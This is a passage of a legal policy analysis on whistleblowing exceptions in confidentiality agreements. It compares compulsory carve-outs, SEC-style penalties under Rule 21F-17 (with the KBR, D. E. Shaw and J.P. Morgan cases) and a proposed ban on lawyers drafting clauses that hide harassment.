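The National Audit Office recommended in 2013 that public bodies put an exception for whistleblowing in every settlement. Protect wants one too, and a respondent to the Legal Services Board suggested copying the finance sector's compulsory wording. The exception would cost employers almost nothing and take away no secrecy they are entitled to, so the case for it is very strong.

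Workers need to be able to understand the wording. From April 2013, the government's lawyers added a sentence stating that "S43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 applies" to protected disclosures. Most workers, unlike lawyers, would have to look up two sections of the Act to learn that they could call a regulator.

Even a clear carve-out would leave some people silent. The NHS consultant had one and still felt gagged by the other terms. Prescott and Starr's experiment suggests that informing people changes some minds but does not remove all of the deterrent. Employers should therefore have to drop contradictory terms, including any requirement to state that there is nothing to report, and perhaps remind workers of their rights when they leave.

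A duty to include a carve-out also needs a consequence for breach. If the only result of omitting the carve-out is that section 43J still applies, a careless employer is no worse off than it was without the duty.

### When the clause itself breaks the law

American securities law imposes such a consequence. Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. The SEC has treated the use of a restrictive clause as a violation in itself, so it does not have to show that anyone threatened to enforce the clause or that a worker stayed silent.

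In April 2015 the SEC imposed its first such fine, $130,000, on the engineering company KBR. KBR had asked witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC fined the company even though it knew of no case in which the statement had stopped anyone from reporting. KBR changed the wording and agreed to contact US employees who had signed the old version, which probably did more than the fine to help those who still believed the warning.

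The fines have since grown. In September 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million. Its employment contracts had banned employees from disclosing confidential information, with no exception for the SEC. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, about 400 departing employees also had to confirm that they had not complained to a government agency. In Britain, section 43J would void the ban as far as it covered protected disclosures, but might not void the required confirmation. The section imposes no fine for either.

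In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements with clients rather than staff. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves. An agreement with an exception for talking to the SEC can therefore still break the SEC's rule if the exception is too narrow.

The rule applies to any "person", so a parent company cannot avoid it because a subsidiary is the employer. It protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, and a company can still forbid its staff to give the same documents to a newspaper. This limit answers most of the concern about trade secrets. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI in 2024 relied on this rule. The lack of any announced result shows its main weakness, which is that enforcement depends on the regulator's willingness to act.

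### Would a British penalty work?

A British version could make it unlawful to ask a worker to sign a term that hinders reports to the police or a prescribed person. It should cover parent companies and terms that take away shares or money, because section 43J is least certain there. To be fair to employers, it could treat them as compliant if they use an approved carve-out and no terms that contradict it, so that a small business with a downloaded contract would know what to add.

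The penalty would not have to be enormous to change standard contracts. If correcting its templates costs a company £2,000, and it thinks doing nothing carries a 5% chance of a £100,000 fine, the expected fine is £5,000 and the correction is worth making. The same fine would probably not deter a company hiding a £20 million fraud. Penalties are therefore likely to work better against habit than against deliberate concealment, and habit is a large part of the problem. The barrister Georgina Calvert-Lee wants legislation to make employers "kick this NDA habit", as So reports.

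The effect of a penalty depends on what triggers it. New Jersey makes whoever tries to enforce a banned clause liable for the other side's legal fees. This helps a worker who has already spoken and faces a claim, but it does nothing for one who stays silent because they believe the clause is binding. California intervenes earlier by making it unlawful to require a worker to sign such a clause.

The British rule would need an enforcer, preferably one that could inspect standard contracts without waiting for a complaint, because workers who believe a clause binds them are unlikely to report it. A regulator could also order employers to write to everyone who had signed, as KBR did. None of this would settle whether a particular disclosure was protected, so a worker who honestly misjudged that could still lose their job.

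### Stop lawyers from writing the clause

Moran and Zelda Perkins, who broke her NDA to speak about Harvey Weinstein, want to ban lawyers from drafting clauses that hide harassment, discrimination or bullying "in any civil case". Moran argues that Parliament has protected one group at a time and left out others, such as freelancers and fans. Her proposal would cover them all, and if a clause were never written, nobody would have to find out later that it was void. Lawyers also have more to lose than their clients, because a serious breach can end a lawyer's career.

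Solicitors in England and Wales already risk discipline for using NDAs to deter people from reporting wrongdoing, but Legal Futures reported action in only 24 cases of alleged misuse. The small number so far is a reason to expect less from a ban. A breach of a clear statutory ban would be easier to prove than a breach of a general professional duty, but the regulator would still have to see the agreement.

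Employers could also write the clause themselves or send one drafted in America, which would be perverse if it removed the one person likely to insist on an exception for whistleblowing. A ban on using clauses to hide harassment also suits settlements much better than employment contracts. In a settlement the lawyer knows what the dispute is about, but a lawyer who drafts a clause covering "any information about the Company" for a new recruit is not yet hiding anything.

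Moran's proposal does not obviously allow for a victim who wants both sides bound to confidentiality. Parliament could deal with this by banning only clauses that silence the victim, or by letting the victim ask for their identity to be kept secret. It would also need to extend the ban beyond harassment, discrimination and bullying to help someone with evidence of an unsafe product.

The three proposals deal with the case for confidentiality in different ways:

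| Proposal | Privacy | Settlement and finality | Real secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory carve-out | Keeps valid promises of privacy | Little effect, because the employer loses only secrecy it could not enforce | Protected, except where a lawful disclosure needs them |
| Penalty for hindering reports to the police or regulators | Keeps promises not to speak publicly, where they are valid | Employers can still settle claims, but cannot buy silence towards the authorities | Protected from competitors and the public |
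| Ban on lawyers drafting NDAs about harassment, discrimination or bullying | Needs an exception for the victim's identity and wishes | Some employers may offer less, though California's experience suggests that most would still settle | Unaffected if the ban covers only information about the misconduct |
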